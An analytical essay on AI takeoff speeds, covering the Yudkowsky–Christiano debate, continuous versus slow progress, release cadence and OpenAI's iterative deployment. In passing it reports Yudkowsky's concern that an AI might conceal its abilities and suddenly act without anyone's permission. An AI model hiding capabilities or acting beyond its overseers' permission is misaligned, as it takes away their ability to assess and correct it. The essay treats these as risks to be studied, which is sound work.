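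The calculation assumes that the future works like the past, which Yudkowsky disputes. He compares AI progress to a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons produces the next (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). If every neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the population shrinks to about 0.005% of its original size over 10,000 generations. At 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. A chart of that average would show a smooth rise of 0.2%, with no sign that anything important had happened. Yudkowsky thinks that AI could cross a similar threshold once it can improve itself.

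*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, questions the comparison. It argues that any AI that can keep improving its own intelligence is in some sense past the threshold, so the important question is how long each improvement takes. It also argues that after a long period of gradual progress, a claim that a sudden jump is imminent needs its own evidence.

A measure can also rise smoothly while useful abilities appear suddenly, as in the dispute over emergent abilities. In a comment that the same post quotes, the writer Gwern pointed out that language models had improved steadily at predicting a standard set of texts, but nobody could tell from those scores when a model would become useful. He added that a smooth trend can consist of separate inventions, each of which eventually stops producing gains, so the trend continues only if somebody finds the next invention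 in time.

### What Christiano and Yudkowsky claimed

Their exchange concerned *takeoff*, the change from AI with a small influence on the world to AI with an overwhelming one. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, which he defines as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3 or 4% he gave for 2021.

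He reasoned that somebody will build a slightly worse AI before an extremely powerful one, and that the slightly worse one will already be very valuable. With many companies competing for that value, no single project should be able to leap far ahead. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

Yudkowsky accepts that every invention has precursors, but denies that a system with 95% of the technology has close to 95% of the effect. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of the same ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain, but have built nothing close to a civilisation. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies try to make their systems useful and so should find the easy gains early.

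They also disagreed about what the public would see. Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep many useful systems off the market, so economic growth could stay on trend until a dangerous AI suddenly acts without needing anyone's permission. An AI might also conceal its abilities. He thinks the decisive system will probably be a research prototype far ahead of anything on sale, in which case a smooth series of public releases would offer little reassurance.

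The sampling problem came up when Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed Codex, the programming system OpenAI released in 2021. Yudkowsky thought Codex had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level, but he was comparing it with earlier products, not with prototypes inside OpenAI. Christiano expected usefulness to rise smoothly, with "step sizes determined by arbitrary decisions about when to release something".

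Both men expected mostly steady trends in the near term, so steady progress so far does little to decide between them. Christiano argued, however, that a view which allows an enormous leap at the end should also predict smaller leaps in particular fields beforehand. If he is right, steady progress is stronger evidence for the gradual view. For example, if the sudden view gives each new record a 10% chance of being a jump and the gradual view gives it 2%, the probability of twelve records without a jump is 28% on the sudden view and 78% on the gradual view. A reader who began with 50% confidence in each view would then become 74% confident in the gradual one. If the sudden view also gives each record a 2% chance until the final leap, the reader would stay at 50%.

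### Continuous progress can be fast

The word "slow" caused much of the confusion. AI Impacts compares Christiano's definition with that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for whom a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff in which the world economy doubles in four years and then in one is slow by Christiano's definition but could be moderate by Bostrom's.

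Christiano's own account of AI research shows how quickly a continuous process can move. He imagined AI making the whole field twice as fast, then twice as fast again six months later, then again after another three months. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings together would take

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months.

Practical limits would stop the acceleration long before progress became infinitely fast. But progress could become many times faster within a year without any break in the curve.

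Later writers therefore distinguished continuous progress from slow progress. In a post on the forecasts of the researcher Tom Davidson, Astral Codex Ten compares AI progress with the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%, and that significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year.

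*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes a similar point by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. For example, AI output might start at 0.1 units and quadruple every year while the rest of the economy stays at 100.

| Year | AI part | Whole economy | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100.1 | – |
| 1 | 0.4 | 100.4 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 101.6 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 6.4 | 106.4 | 4.7% |
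| 4 | 25.6 | 125.6 | 18% |
| 5 | 102.4 | 202.4 | 61% |

The AI part grows at the same rate throughout, but someone watching only total output sees little change for three years and then sees the economy nearly double in two.

Progress can also be continuous relative to computing power and research effort but abrupt in calendar time. *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, a summary of an AI safety report, describes the assumption that general capabilities will not jump if these inputs rise continuously. It also warns that accelerating research could leave developers very little time to notice problems and react.

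### When one release brings two years of progress

A sampling artifact can be as disruptive as a real trend break for people who have to respond to a new model. If the pace quadruples from 14 to 56 points a year and releases stay six months apart, each new model gains 28 points. That is two years of progress at the old pace, and more than the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

On a benchmark with a slope as steep as ARC-AGI's 0.21, a 28-point gain multiplies the odds of success by about 360, so a model that solves 5% of the tasks could have a successor that solves 95%. A school, bank or security team would go from a tool that almost never works to one that almost always does, even though the developer had watched it improve week by week.

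More frequent releases would shrink the steps.

| Pace (points a year) | Release gap | Step | Time the step would take at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6 months | 7 | 6 months |
| 56 | 6 months | 28 | 2 years |
| 56 | 3 months | 14 | 1 year |
| 56 | 6 weeks | 7 | 6 months |

Frequent releases give earlier warning but no more time overall. A regulator who needs a year to write a rule would face models 56 points better by the end of that year, whether the gain came in two steps or eight. By comparison, the whole rise in the record from GPT-4 to November 2026 was about 48 points. Frequent releases also can't split a true level jump into smaller steps, because there is no intermediate model to release unless the developer deliberately makes a weaker version.

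### OpenAI's case for frequent release

OpenAI calls its version of this remedy *iterative deployment*. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all cognitive work, to arrive in one sudden jump, so it withheld GPT-2 at first. The company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It believes gradual releases reveal threats that laboratory tests miss and give society time to adapt.

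This argument works only if the underlying trend is both continuous and slow enough for people to learn between releases. OpenAI expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, so it doesn't use "continuous" to mean slow. MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, calls the company's message about pace confusing in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* and asks what "continuous" is supposed to mean.

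Frequent release also has drawbacks. Each new model gives more people access to abilities they can misuse, and a successful launch pushes rivals to hurry. OpenAI acknowledged both problems, as well as social and economic disruption, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, and wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted.

If more frequent releases increase competition and so speed up progress, they will shrink the steps by less. At the original pace, halving a six-month gap between releases should cut the step from 7 points to 3.5. If the extra competition made progress 50% faster, the step would shrink only to 5.25 points, and after a year models would be 7 points more capable than at the original pace.

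According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the burden of proof in the company's post, which he argued subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. By contrast, OpenAI held back GPT-2 because of what people might do with it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a case that the company saw as support for its approach. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The episode is good evidence for using a model in stages, but it doesn't show that the public needs frequent access for developers to find such failures, because OpenAI learned these lessons before any public release.

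A developer can publish test results for a model without releasing it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. This gives outsiders some of the benefit of a release, because they learn roughly how large the next step will be, but they get no practical experience with the model.

### After a pause in releases

If a developer stops releasing models but keeps working, the next release shows all the progress made during the gap. Extending a six-month gap to nine months raises the step from 7 to 10.5 points when progress is 14 points a year, and from 28 to 42 points when it is 56 points a year. A pause in releases therefore creates a larger public shock when progress is fast, which is also when a developer is most likely to want to pause.

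If the developer halts development as well as releases, the next step need not be larger, but that depends on what continues during the halt. Christiano thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing. By then the AI would be strong enough to accelerate research greatly at once. He was discussing the use of AI in research, not public releases, but a halt in development could have a similar effect if computing power and untested ideas accumulated in the meantime. The pauses of 2026 were too short to test this.

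A developer that has kept working through a pause in releases can still avoid one large step by releasing weaker versions first. It could split a 42-point step into three 14-point releases, a month apart. The public would then wait two more months for the best model, and at 56 points a year the developer would gain about another 9 points in that time.
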